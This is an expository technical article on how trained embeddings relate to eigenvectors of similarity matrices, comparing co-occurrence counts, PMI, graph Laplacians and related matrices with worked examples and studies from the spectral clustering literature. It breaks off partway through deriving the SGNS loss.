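# Which Similarity Matrix a Neural Network Implicitly Factorizes, and Why Spectral Predictions Depend on It

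## Similarity matrices, eigenvectors and the claim that embeddings follow them

A neural network that works with words stores a list of numbers for each word, called its embedding. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the points can't be drawn, but the distances and angles between them can still be measured. The points are scattered at random before training, but afterward they often form recognizable patterns, such as the twelve months arranged in a circle. The same is true for items other than words, such as the nodes of a graph, which is a set of items with links between some of them.

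One explanation for these patterns starts from the training data. A table with a row and a column for every word can record which words appear near which others in the text. Such a table is a similarity matrix. According to this explanation, a trained network's embeddings line up with the matrix's leading eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the matrix. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) make this claim for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They say that the first principal component of the embeddings encodes the strongest eigenvector of a normalized co-occurrence matrix, the second component encodes the second strongest, and so on. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to networks that memorize the links of a graph in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is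 unclear why*. If the claim holds, the geometry inside a trained network can be calculated from the data alone.

The same data can yield many similarity matrices. The entries can be raw counts, counts divided by how common each word is, or counts subtracted from another quantity, and the eigenvectors can change with this choice. A spectral prediction uses the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a chosen matrix to predict embedding geometry. It may fail simply because the chosen matrix differs from the one the network approximates.

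### Eigenvectors on a corpus of four words

Two words count as occurring together if they are at most T positions apart, where T is the size of the context window. If the corpus is the single sentence "cold cool warm hot" and T = 1, the pairs that occur together are cold–cool, cool–warm and warm–hot.

We now give the words the numbers (2, 1, −1, −2), in sentence order, and replace each number with the average of its neighbours' numbers. Cold has only one neighbour, cool, so its new number is 1. Cool's neighbours are cold (2) and warm (−1), so it gets ½. Warm gets −½ and hot gets −1. The new list, (1, ½, −½, −1), is half the old one. Most starting lists would not simply be rescaled. A list that an operation only rescales is an eigenvector of that operation, and the scaling factor, here ½, is its eigenvalue.

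Averaging over neighbours is an operation that a matrix can carry out: multiply the numbers in each row of the matrix by the matching numbers in the list, and add them up. This particular matrix has four eigenvectors:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1
- (2, 1, −1, −2), with eigenvalue ½
- (2, −1, −1, 2), with eigenvalue −½
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue −1

The eigenvectors run from smooth to jagged. The first is flat, the second slopes from cold to hot, the third has one sign at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle, and the last changes sign at every step. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called a mode.

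Things are tidier when the matrix is symmetric, meaning that the entry for cold–cool equals the entry for cool–cold. All the eigenvalues are then real numbers, and one can choose eigenvectors at right angles to each other. (Two lists are at right angles when their dot product is zero; to get the dot product, multiply them number by number and add.) A symmetric matrix M also splits into a sum of simple pieces,

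M = λ₁φ₁φ₁ᵀ + λ₂φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

where each φ is an eigenvector scaled to length one, λ is its eigenvalue, and φφᵀ is just a multiplication table whose entry for words i and j is the i-th number of φ times the j-th. The number of pieces with a nonzero λ is the rank of the matrix. Keep only the d pieces whose λ is largest in size and the result is a low-rank approximation. No other matrix of rank d comes closer to M, if closeness means the sum of squared errors over all the entries.

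Singular value decomposition gives a similar factorization for any matrix, including one that is not symmetric or square. The factorization is M = UΣVᵀ, where U contains a set of perpendicular vectors for the rows, V contains another set for the columns, and Σ contains nonnegative strengths called singular values. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

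Principal component analysis starts from a cloud of points instead of a table. It subtracts the average point, then finds the direction in which the cloud spreads most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Most published pictures of embeddings plot the first two or three of these directions. This procedure is equivalent to an eigenvector calculation. If the centred embeddings are the rows of a matrix W, the Gram matrix WWᵀ is the table of every dot product between two embeddings. Its eigenvectors give each word's position along each principal component, up to scale, and its eigenvalues measure the spread.

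A picture of a trained network shows the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the network. The claim under examination is that they match the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the data. If the constant vector (1, 1, 1, …) is an eigenvector of the data matrix, centring (subtracting the average point) removes that eigenvector and leaves the others unchanged. Otherwise, centring can distort the others. Karkada and colleagues point out that centring is harmless for the months but not for historical years.

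### Implicit factorization

Methods that train dot products link neural networks to such a matrix. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) studied one of them, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), which the word2vec software uses. SGNS gives each word one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as a neighbour, or context. Training raises the dot product of the word and context vectors for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random.

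If the word vectors are the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors are the rows of a matrix C, the product WCᵀ has one entry for each word-context pair. The target matrix is what WCᵀ would equal if training minimized the loss with no limit on the vectors' dimension. Levy and Goldberg found that for SGNS, each entry of the target matrix is the pair's pointwise mutual information (defined below) minus a constant. The factorization is implicit because the software never constructs the target matrix.

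Real vectors do have limited length. Vectors of d numbers can only produce a table of rank d, so training has to approximate the target. When every entry counts equally, the best approximation is the truncated one described above, and the embeddings inherit the d strongest modes. Karkada and colleagues write the result as

W_iμ = Φ_iμ √|λ_μ|

The μ-th number in word i's embedding is the i-th number of the μ-th eigenvector, times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. The square root appears because the factor λ is split evenly between the word vector and the context vector. That even split is partly a convention. One can also put all of Σ into the word vectors, but Levy and Goldberg found that the even split worked better in practice, though they acknowledged having no theoretical explanation. The choice changes how strongly each mode appears but not its shape.

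A network can learn modes with negative eigenvalues only if its weights are untied. With tied weights, it uses the same vectors for both factors, so the matrix it learns is WWᵀ, which cannot have negative eigenvalues. With untied weights, the factors use separate sets of vectors, and the second set can carry the minus sign.

A theorist also has to specify which rows of the matrix a prediction covers. The months are twelve words in a vocabulary of many thousands. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings are long enough to reproduce all of it, the dot products among the months equal the months' twelve-by-twelve block of the matrix, and a theorist can work with that block alone. Shorter embeddings keep only the leading modes of the full matrix, so the dot products among the months also depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

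### The candidate matrices

The raw counts for the four-word corpus fill a small table.

| | cold | cool | warm | hot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| warm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This table is a co-occurrence matrix. It is also the adjacency matrix A of a graph whose nodes are the words and whose link weights are the counts. Here, the graph is a chain of four nodes. Each row total is the degree of that row's node, and the degree matrix D has these degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

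Dividing every count by the grand total, 6, turns it into a probability, p(i, j). The separate probability p(i) is the row total divided by 6. Cool therefore has p = 1/3 and cold only 1/6, although each occurs once in the text, because cool has two neighbours. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two kinds of probability:

PMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

For cold and cool, the ratio is (1/6) / (1/6 × 1/3) = 3, so the pair occurs three times as often as it would by chance, and its PMI is log 3, or 1.10. Cool and warm occur together just as often as cold and cool, but their ratio is only 1.5 because warm is twice as common as cold.

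Cold and hot never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, and the matrix cannot be decomposed. Levy and Goldberg discuss the usual fixes, which are to add a small count to every pair, to write 0 for unseen pairs, or to replace every negative value with 0, which gives positive PMI. Under the second fix, a pair that never co-occurs can score higher than a pair of common words that co-occurs once, because the latter's PMI is negative. Karkada and colleagues instead use M\*, which subtracts the chance probability of co-occurrence from the observed probability and divides the result by the average of the two. M\* is close to PMI for pairs near chance level and always lies between −2 and 2, with cold–hot at −2.

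The transition matrix P = D⁻¹A is A with each row divided by its total. Its entries are the probabilities of stepping from one node to another in a random walk, and multiplying by P performs the averaging described at the start of this section. P is not symmetric, since cold leads to cool with probability 1 but cool leads to cold with probability ½. Its eigenvectors need not be at right angles. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1, 2) are both eigenvectors of P, and their dot product is 2.

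That leaves the three graph Laplacians, which von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out side by side. The combinatorial Laplacian is L = D − A. For any list of numbers f on the nodes,

fᵀLf = ½ Σ A_ij (f_i − f_j)²

with the sum running over all i and j. So L measures how much linked nodes disagree. The sloping list (2, 1, −1, −2) scores 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, or 0.6 after division by the sum of its squares. The zigzag (1, −1, 1, −1) scores 12, or 3 after the same division, and the flat list scores 0. Low eigenvalues of a Laplacian therefore belong to smooth modes. The two normalized Laplacians bring in the degrees, in different ways.

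| Matrix | Formula | cold–cool | cool–warm | What it keeps | What it divides out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts (adjacency matrix) | A | 1 | 1 | How often the pair occurs, including the effect of how common each word is | Nothing |
| PMI | log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] | 1.10 | 0.41 | How far the pair departs from chance | The frequency of both words |
| M\* | (p(i, j) − p(i) p(j)) / ½(p(i, j) + p(i) p(j)) | 1.00 | 0.40 | Nearly the same as PMI, within fixed bounds | The frequency of both words |
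| Transition matrix | P = D⁻¹A | 1 from cold, ½ from cool | ½ | The mix of neighbours around the row's word | The total of the row's word only |
| Combinatorial Laplacian | L = D − A | −1 | −1 | The counts, with each word's total on the diagonal | Nothing |
| Symmetric-normalized Laplacian | I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) | −0.71 | −0.50 | The count relative to the geometric mean of the two totals | The square root of each word's total |
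| Random-walk Laplacian | I − D⁻¹A | −1 from cold, −½ from cool | −½ | The same mix of neighbours as P | The total of the row's word only |

(I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.)

The random-walk Laplacian has the same eigenvectors as the transition matrix, but each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 − λ. In ordinary text, a wider window would also pair some words with themselves. These self-pairs enter the counts, PMI and the transition matrix, but von Luxburg notes that they cancel out of L. Every row of the table has a separate version for each window size. With T = 2, for example, cold–warm and cool–hot also become pairs.

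### What a spectral prediction contains

A complete prediction fixes the shape of each mode, the order of the modes and their strengths.

An eigenvector's shape is the pattern of its values over the items. For the transition matrix of the four-word corpus, plotting the sloping mode on the horizontal axis and the ends-against-middle mode on the vertical axis places the words on a horseshoe, with cold and hot at the two tips. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives the example of a family tree of organisms, where one mode is positive on the plant words and negative on the animal words. The overall sign of a mode is arbitrary. If two modes have the same eigenvalue, any rotation of the pair is an equally good pair of eigenvectors, so the theory predicts only the plane they span, not the axes within it.

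The order of the modes matters because a network with d-dimensional embeddings keeps only d of them, and a figure shows only two or three. The leading modes have the largest eigenvalues for counts, PMI and the transition matrix, but the smallest for Laplacians, so von Luxburg's "first k eigenvectors" are those with the k smallest eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues can also change the order. The transition matrix's zigzag mode ranks last by eigenvalue but ties for first by absolute value, which is the ranking singular value decomposition uses.

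The strength of a mode is the spread of the embeddings along it. Nava and Wyart read it from the eigenvalues of their matrix, each of which gives the variance along one principal direction. Two modes of equal strength can put a set of words on a circle. If one has four times the eigenvalue of the other, the circle becomes an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. A Laplacian's eigenvalues can't be used directly as strengths, because its smoothest modes, which should be the strongest, have the smallest eigenvalues. They need a rule that converts small eigenvalues into large strengths. One such rule is to take 1 − λ, which for the random-walk Laplacian gives the eigenvalues of the transition matrix.

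### Which graph, and which Laplacian

Papers in this literature often refer to "the graph" and "the Laplacian" as if there were only one of each. Von Luxburg warned in 2007 that "there is no unique convention which matrix exactly is called 'graph Laplacian'" and that authors tend to give the name to whichever matrix they use.

The warning still applies. Noroozizadeh and colleagues variously describe the learned embeddings as eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, top eigenvectors of the negative Laplacian (roughly A − D), and top eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a graph in its prompt and uses Σ A_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² to measure how well the model's internal vectors fit that graph. The formula is written in terms of the adjacency matrix, but by the identity above it equals twice the disagreement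 score of the combinatorial Laplacian. Karkada and colleagues say in a footnote that by "co-occurrence statistics" they mean M\*, not the raw probabilities.

*Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (Qiu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) is more explicit than most and derives a separate target matrix for each of four graph embedding methods. LINE, the simplest of the four, has the matrix log(vol(G) D⁻¹AD⁻¹) − log b, where vol(G) is the sum of all degrees and b is the number of random pairs drawn for each real one. With b = 1, the four-word chain gives log 3 for cold–cool, the PMI computed earlier. DeepWalk, another of the four methods, has a more complicated formula, yet the abstract summarizes the method as a transformation of the "normalized Laplacian".

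The matrices give different numbers even on four words, so the shorthand is not always harmless. In the mode that slopes from "cold" to "hot", the distance of "cool" from the centre, as a fraction of the distance of "cold", is 0.41 for the combinatorial Laplacian, 0.50 for the transition matrix and the random-walk Laplacian, 0.62 for raw counts, 0.68 for M\* and 0.71 for the symmetric-normalized Laplacian. This mode comes first in M\*, but in all the others it comes second, after a smoother mode. All the matrices put the four words in the same order along the slope, so a plot that shows only the order cannot distinguish between the matrices.

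## When the candidate matrices share eigenvectors and when they differ

On the four-word corpus, the candidate matrices give different distances between "cool" and the centre because the words have different degrees. Cold and hot have one neighbour each, while cool and warm have two. If every word had the same degree, all the matrices would have the same eigenvectors.

### Regular graphs

A graph is regular if every node has the same degree d. Its degree matrix is D = dI, so multiplying or dividing by D only rescales things. Suppose v is an eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, with Av = μv. Then:

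- For the transition matrix, Pv = Av/d = (μ/d)v.
- For the combinatorial Laplacian, Lv = dv − Av = (d − μ)v.
- The symmetric-normalized and random-walk Laplacians both equal I − A/d, so each turns v into (1 − μ/d)v.

So v is an eigenvector of all five matrices. Since A is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the same argument applies to each. The order of the modes also agrees, because the largest μ gives the smallest Laplacian eigenvalue.

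The result extends to PMI if all links have equal weight. On a regular graph with n nodes of degree d, every linked pair has the same PMI, log(n/d). If unlinked pairs are set to zero, the PMI matrix is A times log(n/d). M\* has one value for linked pairs and −2 for all others, so it is a multiple of A with 2 subtracted from every entry. This subtraction changes only the eigenvalue of the constant eigenvector (1, 1, 1, …), because the entries of each of the other eigenvectors sum to zero.

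On a connected graph, the agreement also requires regularity. The flat list is always an eigenvector of L because each row of L sums to zero. Multiplying A by the flat list gives the list of degrees, which is a multiple of the flat list only if all degrees are equal.

### Rings

The simplest regular graph with an interesting shape is a ring, where each node has one neighbour on either side. Number the nodes j = 1 to n and give node j the value cos(θj). Multiplying by A adds up the two neighbours' values:

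cos(θ(j − 1)) + cos(θ(j + 1)) = 2 cos θ · cos(θj)

The result is the original list times 2 cos θ, so the cosine is an eigenvector. The same identity works for sin(θj). The wave must repeat after n steps, so θ must be a whole multiple of 2π/n.

For a ring of twelve months, the slowest wave has θ = 30°. Its sine and cosine share the eigenvalue 1.73 in A, 0.87 in P, 0.27 in L and 0.13 in the two normalized Laplacians. Plotting the cosine against the sine places the months 30° apart on a circle. The plot is a circle rather than an ellipse for all of these matrices because the two modes have equal eigenvalues in each.

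Sines and cosines are still the eigenvectors of any matrix whose entries depend only on how far apart two nodes are around the ring. This includes counts from wider context windows, which change the strengths of the modes, and PMI and M\* computed from those counts. A circle in a network's embeddings is therefore evidence that the data have a ring's symmetry, but it doesn't show which of these matrices the network factorizes. To distinguish them, one needs items with unequal degrees.

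Irregular graphs, whose nodes differ in degree, are easy to find. In a rectangular grid, a corner has two neighbours, a node along an edge has three, and an interior node has four. In a tree, leaves have one neighbour and branching nodes have several. In a text, a word's degree is roughly proportional to how often it occurs, so an ordinary vocabulary is far from regular.

### Unequal degrees

The random-walk and symmetric-normalized Laplacians stay closely related even when degrees differ. Write S for D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), the matrix that the symmetric-normalized Laplacian subtracts from I. Since P = D⁻¹A, we have S = D^(1/2)PD^(−1/2). If Pu = λu, then

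S(D^(1/2)u) = D^(1/2)Pu = λD^(1/2)u

The eigenvalue is unchanged, and the eigenvector u becomes D^(1/2)u, so each node's value is multiplied by the square root of its degree. For a word 10,000 times as common as another, this factor is 100 times as large. The flat mode of P becomes a mode proportional to the square root of each word's degree.

No such conversion exists for the combinatorial Laplacian. To see why, compare what its smoothest non-flat mode minimizes with what the random-walk version minimizes:

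- combinatorial Laplacian: fᵀLf / Σ f_i²
- random-walk Laplacian: fᵀLf / Σ d_i f_i²

Here d_i is the degree of node i. Both ratios have the same numerator, which measures disagreement between linked nodes, but their denominators differ. In the random-walk version, a large value on a well-connected node increases the denominator, and so lowers the ratio, more than the same value on a poorly connected node. The values that minimize each ratio depend on the whole graph, so multiplying each node's value by some function of its degree will not generally turn one solution into the other.

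The leading eigenvectors of A maximize fᵀAf / Σ f_i², where fᵀAf = Σ d_i f_i² − fᵀLf. This ratio is higher when linked nodes have similar values and when large values fall on high-degree nodes, so the leading eigenvectors balance these two effects.

### The path of four nodes

The four-word corpus can be solved by hand. Reversing the path swaps cold with hot and cool with warm but leaves every candidate matrix unchanged, so each mode either stays the same or changes sign under the swap. The mode that separates the two ends changes sign, so it has the form (1, x, −x, −1), where x is the ratio of cool's value to cold's. Each matrix then gives two equations, one from cold's row and one from cool's.

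For the combinatorial Laplacian, cold's row gives 1 − x = λ and cool's row gives 3x − 1 = λx. Substituting for λ gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or 0.414.

For the adjacency matrix, the equations are x = μ and 1 − x = μx. Together they give x² + x − 1 = 0 and x = 0.618.

The transition matrix's mode is (2, 1, −1, −2), as found earlier, so x = ½. The inner nodes have degree 2 and the ends have degree 1, so the square-root rule gives x = √2 × ½ ≈ 0.707 for the symmetric-normalized matrix.

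For PMI with missing pairs set to zero, the cool–warm entry is 0.369 times the cold–cool entry, and x is the positive root of x² + 0.369x − 1 = 0, which is 0.832.

| Matrix | Equation for x | x | Cool–warm gap divided by cold–cool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial Laplacian | x² + 2x − 1 = 0 | 0.414 | 1.4 |
| Transition matrix, random-walk Laplacian | 2x² + x − 1 = 0 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| Adjacency matrix | x² + x − 1 = 0 | 0.618 | 3.2 |
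| M\* | x² + 0.8x − 1 = 0 | 0.677 | 4.2 |
| Symmetric-normalized Laplacian | x² + 0.707x − 1 = 0 | 0.707 | 4.8 |
| PMI, missing pairs set to zero | x² + 0.369x − 1 = 0 | 0.832 | 9.9 |

(Each equation also has a negative solution, which belongs to the zigzag mode.)

The last column shows how the fractions affect a plot of the four words. The combinatorial Laplacian spaces the words fairly evenly, so a reader would see a gradual scale. PMI puts cold and cool almost on top of each other, does the same with warm and hot, and leaves a gap about ten times as wide between the two pairs, so a reader would see two clusters.

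In the bottom four rows, the number in front of x is the ratio of the cool–warm link's strength to the cold–cool link's. For M\*, 2 is added to each entry before taking the ratio. The raw counts make the two links equal. The other matrices give the cool–warm link less weight because both of its words are common, and the weaker this middle link is, the farther apart the two halves of the path are.

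The smoothest mode also differs. It has the form (1, y, y, 1), where y is 1 for the combinatorial Laplacian and the transition matrix, 1.20 for PMI with zeros, 1.41 for the symmetric-normalized Laplacian and 1.62 for the adjacency matrix. When y = 1, the mode is flat and centring removes it. Otherwise, part of it remains after centring and takes up a principal component that mostly reflects degree.

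### Longer paths

Along the slope, the matrices differ only in how they space the four words. On longer paths, some of them also put the words in the wrong order.

Away from the ends of a path, the combinatorial Laplacian, the transition matrix and the adjacency matrix all impose the same condition, which is that the two neighbours' values add up to a constant times the node's own value. Waves satisfy it, as they do on a ring. The matrices differ in what happens at the ends, and a convenient way to describe this is to imagine one extra node beyond each end:

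- For the combinatorial Laplacian, the extra node copies the end node's value.
- For the transition matrix, it copies the value of the node next to the end.
- For the adjacency matrix, it is fixed at zero.

On a path graph, the eigenvector that separates the two ends is half a cosine wave for the combinatorial Laplacian or the transition matrix, with its extreme values at the ends. For the adjacency matrix it is a full sine wave, which starts near zero, peaks about a quarter of the way along, crosses zero in the middle and returns toward zero at the far end. If the path has six or more nodes, the adjacency eigenvector places the second node further from zero than the end node.

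With twelve nodes, the ratio of the second node's value to the end node's is 0.93 for the combinatorial Laplacian and 0.96 for the transition matrix, so these two have nearly converged. The ratio is 1.36 for both the symmetric-normalized Laplacian and PMI with zeros, 1.65 for M\*, and 1.77 for the adjacency matrix.

Plotted against each other, the first two non-flat modes of the combinatorial Laplacian put the twelve nodes on a horseshoe, with the ends of the path at the tips. The first two modes of the adjacency matrix put them on a loop that nearly closes, with the ends of the path less than half as far apart as the third and tenth nodes. A researcher who assumed a Laplacian might take that loop as a sign that the data were cyclic.

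### Degree spread

The path has only two unusual nodes. To see how far apart the matrices can drift in general, Lutzeyer and Walden (2017), in *Comparing Graph Spectra of Adjacency and Laplacian Matrices*, shifted and rescaled the eigenvalues of one matrix to match those of another as closely as possible, and then bounded the mismatch that remained. If d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest degrees, the bounds are

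- adjacency matrix and combinatorial Laplacian: (d_max − d_min) / 2
- combinatorial and random-walk Laplacians: 2(d_max − d_min) / (d_max + d_min)
- adjacency matrix and random-walk Laplacian: 3(d_max − d_min) / (d_max + d_min)

All three bounds are zero on a regular graph. For the four-word path, the first bound is 0.5, and the largest actual mismatch is about 0.3. The bounds apply to eigenvalues, so they limit how much the order and strength of the modes can change, but they do not directly limit changes in their shape.

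In one of Lutzeyer and Walden's examples, the choice of Laplacian changes the order of the eigenvectors but not the eigenvectors themselves. The graph consists of nine separate pairs of linked nodes and a group of 18 nodes that all link to each other. Each component is regular, so all the matrices can use the same eigenvectors. The first ten identify the ten components. An eigenvector that separates the two members of a pair has eigenvalue 2 in both the combinatorial and the random-walk Laplacian. One that separates members of the large group has eigenvalue 18 in the combinatorial Laplacian but only 18/17, or about 1.06, in the random-walk Laplacian. The combinatorial Laplacian therefore splits the pairs first, and the random-walk Laplacian splits the large group first. When Lutzeyer and Walden clustered the nodes at the next big gap in each list of eigenvalues, the combinatorial Laplacian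 broke every pair and kept the large group whole, while the random-walk Laplacian did the reverse. A 19-dimensional embedding would also keep different information under the two Laplacians, even though they share the same eigenvectors.

*Extending the Davis-Kahan theorem for comparing eigenvectors of two symmetric matrices I* (Lutzeyer and Walden, 2019) compares the eigenvectors themselves. It extends a theorem that bounds the distance between the spaces spanned by two sets of eigenvectors. On regular graphs, the extension automatically finds the right conversion between the unnormalized and normalized Laplacians. The companion paper, *Extending the Davis–Kahan theorem for comparing eigenvectors of two symmetric matrices II* (Lutzeyer and Walden, 2019), applies the bound to 25 random graphs, each with 300 nodes in three equal groups and a link probability of 0.6 inside a group and 0.1 between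 groups. It compares the two eigenvectors that identify the groups.

The bound between the adjacency matrix and the symmetric-normalized Laplacian was low, so those two must have nearly the same modes. The bounds between the combinatorial Laplacian and either of the others were much higher, and they rose with the degree spread. But these are upper limits, and the measured distances stayed roughly constant as the spread varied. In further simulations, all the bounds fell as the graphs grew from 30 nodes to 300. This makes sense because large random graphs with equal groups are close to regular. Every node has the same expected degree, and the relative variation around it shrinks as the graph grows. In the 300-node graphs, the expected degree is about 80, and chance moves a node's actual degree by about 6 or 7.

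Which matrices agree depends on the graph. On a long path, the combinatorial Laplacian is close to the random-walk Laplacian and the adjacency matrix is the outlier, but on these random graphs the combinatorial Laplacian is the outlier. A likely reason is that its diagonal contains the raw degrees. A list that is zero except at one node has a disagreement score equal to that node's degree, so a node with very few links can produce a low-eigenvalue mode almost by itself.

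Zachary's karate club, a small real network, shows a similar pattern. It records who interacted with whom among the 34 members of a university club that later split in two. Lutzeyer and Walden used the first two eigenvectors of each matrix to divide the members into two groups. The adjacency matrix reproduced the actual split. The two normalized Laplacians each misplaced one member, who is also hard to classify with other methods, and the combinatorial Laplacian misplaced six. However, this is a single graph with only one known grouping to compare against.

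### Two correct groupings of one brain

When a graph has more than one meaningful grouping, the choice of matrix can determine which one spectral clustering recovers. Priebe, Park and colleagues (2019), in *On a two-truths phenomenon in spectral graph clustering*, demonstrated this on brain networks built from 114 diffusion MRI scans, two from each of 57 people. In each scan's graph, the nodes were small brain regions and the links were nerve-fibre tracts estimated from the scan. A typical graph had about 40,000 nodes and 2 million links, for an average degree of about 100. Each node was labelled as left or right hemisphere and as grey or white matter.

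They embedded each graph twice, once with the leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix A and once with those of S, the normalized matrix from earlier in this section. (They call S the normalized Laplacian, and it has the same eigenvectors as I − S.) They scaled the eigenvectors as in the factorization formula for word embeddings, then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the points and compared the clusters with the labels.

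They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. In almost all of the 114 graphs, the clusters from the normalized Laplacian agreed better with the hemispheres than with the tissue types, while those from the adjacency matrix agreed better with the tissue types.

In that comparison, the number of dimensions and clusters varied along with the matrix. An automatic procedure chose them separately for each embedding, giving the normalized Laplacian 30 to 60 dimensions and 2 to 20 clusters, and the adjacency matrix 2 to 20 dimensions and 10 to 50 clusters. The researchers' simulation better isolates the effect of the matrix because both embeddings had two dimensions and two clusters. They averaged the scans, measured how densely the four types of node (left grey, left white, right grey and right white) link to one another,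 and generated random graphs with those densities. The normalized Laplacian found the hemispheres with an index above 0.95 in more than 95% of runs. The adjacency matrix found the tissue types with an index above 0.95 just as often.

The explanation uses a stochastic block model, a random graph in which the probability of a link depends only on the two nodes' groups, called blocks. With two blocks, let a and c be the link probabilities inside each block and b the probability between them. If a and c are both much larger than b, the graph has affinity structure, with two dense communities and few links between them, as in the case of the hemispheres. If a is much larger than both b and c, the graph has core–periphery structure, with one dense block and a sparse remainder, as in the case of the tissue types.

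Normalization would matter more for a core and periphery because it removes much of the contrast in degree that sets the core apart. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the two blocks are the same size and links within the core are five times as dense as all other links. A core node then has three times the degree of a peripheral node. In the leading mode of the average adjacency matrix, the core nodes' values are 4.2 times as large as the peripheral nodes', but in the leading mode of S they are only √3 (about 1.7) times as large.

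If the graph has two equally dense communities of equal size, all nodes have the same expected degree. The average graph is therefore regular, and both matrices put the centres of the two clusters in the same relative positions. Any difference in how well the matrices separate the communities must come from the scatter of the points around those centres.

### Limit theorems for the scatter

Tang and Priebe (2018) worked out this scatter for large graphs in *Limit theorems for eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian for random graphs*. In their model, each node has a hidden position, and the probability of a link between two nodes is the dot product of their positions. Many block models, including the affinity model above, are special cases in which all nodes in a block share one position.

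Up to a rotation, a node's adjacency embedding is its hidden position plus random error. Its normalized embedding is the hidden position divided by the square root of the node's expected degree, plus random error. As the number of nodes n grows, both errors approach multivariate normal distributions whose shapes depend on the node's position. In a block model, each block therefore appears as a cloud of points with its own centre and elliptical spread. The theorems require fairly dense graphs, in which the average degree grows at least as fast as a power of log n (the fourth or higher).

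The clouds' shapes affect which embedding looks better. Sarkar and Bickel compared the average distance between nodes and the centre of their block. They found that normalization often reduces the variance within a block, sometimes by a factor of four, without bringing the blocks closer together. Tang and Priebe later objected that this measure suits only K-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest centre. A long, thin cloud can have a large variance and still be easy to separate from its neighbour.

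They used Chernoff information instead. It measures how fast the best possible classifier's error falls as data grows, so it does not depend on any particular clustering method. The ratio ρ is the adjacency embedding's Chernoff information divided by the normalized embedding's. For large graphs, the adjacency embedding is better if ρ is above 1, and the normalized embedding is better if ρ is below 1. They concluded that neither embedding is better in general.

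Cape, Tang and Priebe (2018), in *On spectral embedding performance and elucidating network structure in stochastic block model*, mapped out where each of them wins. For two blocks of equal size, with link probability a inside each block and b between them, they found an exact formula:

ρ = 1 + (a − b)² [8ab − 3a(1 − a) − 3b(1 − b)] / (4(a + b)² [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)])

Everything outside the first square bracket is positive, so the sign of that bracket determines which embedding is better. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, ρ is 0.86 and the normalized embedding is better. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, ρ is 1.04 and the adjacency embedding is slightly better. The normalized embedding is always better when b < a ≤ 3/7, and the adjacency embedding is always better when a + b > 1. As the number of equal communities grows, ρ approaches 1 and the difference in performance disappears.

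For core–periphery graphs, the ratio had to be computed numerically. The adjacency embedding does better once the link probability inside the core exceeds a threshold, which is about 1/4 when the core contains half the nodes and about 1/2 when it contains a quarter. Normalization does better on very sparse core–periphery graphs. This doesn't fit well with the brain study, where only about 0.25% of possible links exist in a typical scan, yet the adjacency matrix did better at finding the tissue types. The theorems assume an ideal block model and the best possible classifier, and Priebe and colleagues acknowledge that real brain networks are not block models of this kind.

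Simulations in the 2016 preprint of *Limit theorems for eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian for random graphs* show how large the differences can be on graphs of moderate size. Each row gives the average share of nodes placed in the wrong block, over 1,000 random graphs.

| Block model | Nodes | Adjacency error | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, dense (link probabilities 0.36 to 0.56) | 200 | 7.9% | 8.3% |
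| Two blocks, sparse (0.04 to 0.09) | 400 | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Three blocks, dense (0.9 inside, 0.72 between) | 800 | 29% | 38% |
| Three blocks, sparser (0.34 inside, 0.15 between) | 1,600 | 18% | 6% |

In the three-block models, one block holds 80% of the nodes and the other two hold 10% each. The theoretical ratio ρ is about 1.01 for the dense version and 0.98 for the sparser one, so the two embeddings look tied in both cases. The ratio correctly predicts which embedding performs better, but not by how much. On a graph of 1,600 nodes, one embedding makes three times as many errors as the other.

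## How the training loss sets the entries of the matrix

In the comparisons above, researchers chose a matrix and computed its eigenvectors. In word2vec, the training loss determines the target matrix instead, and small changes to the loss change its entries. Levy and Goldberg found the entries for SGNS with a short calculation.

### From the SGNS loss to PMI

For a word w and a context word c whose vectors have dot product x, SGNS models the probability that the pair came from real text with the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases.

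Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair (w, c) occurs, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs containing each word, and N the total number of pairs. For every real pair, the software also makes k false pairs, called negative samples, by keeping w and drawing a random context word each time, which is c with probability #(c)/N. Since w appears in #(w) real pairs, (w, c) appears as a negative sample about k #(w) #(c) / N times.

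Training maximizes the sum of a term for the real pairs and a term for the negative samples:

ℓ(x) = #(w, c) log σ(x) + [k #(w) #(c) / N] log σ(−x)

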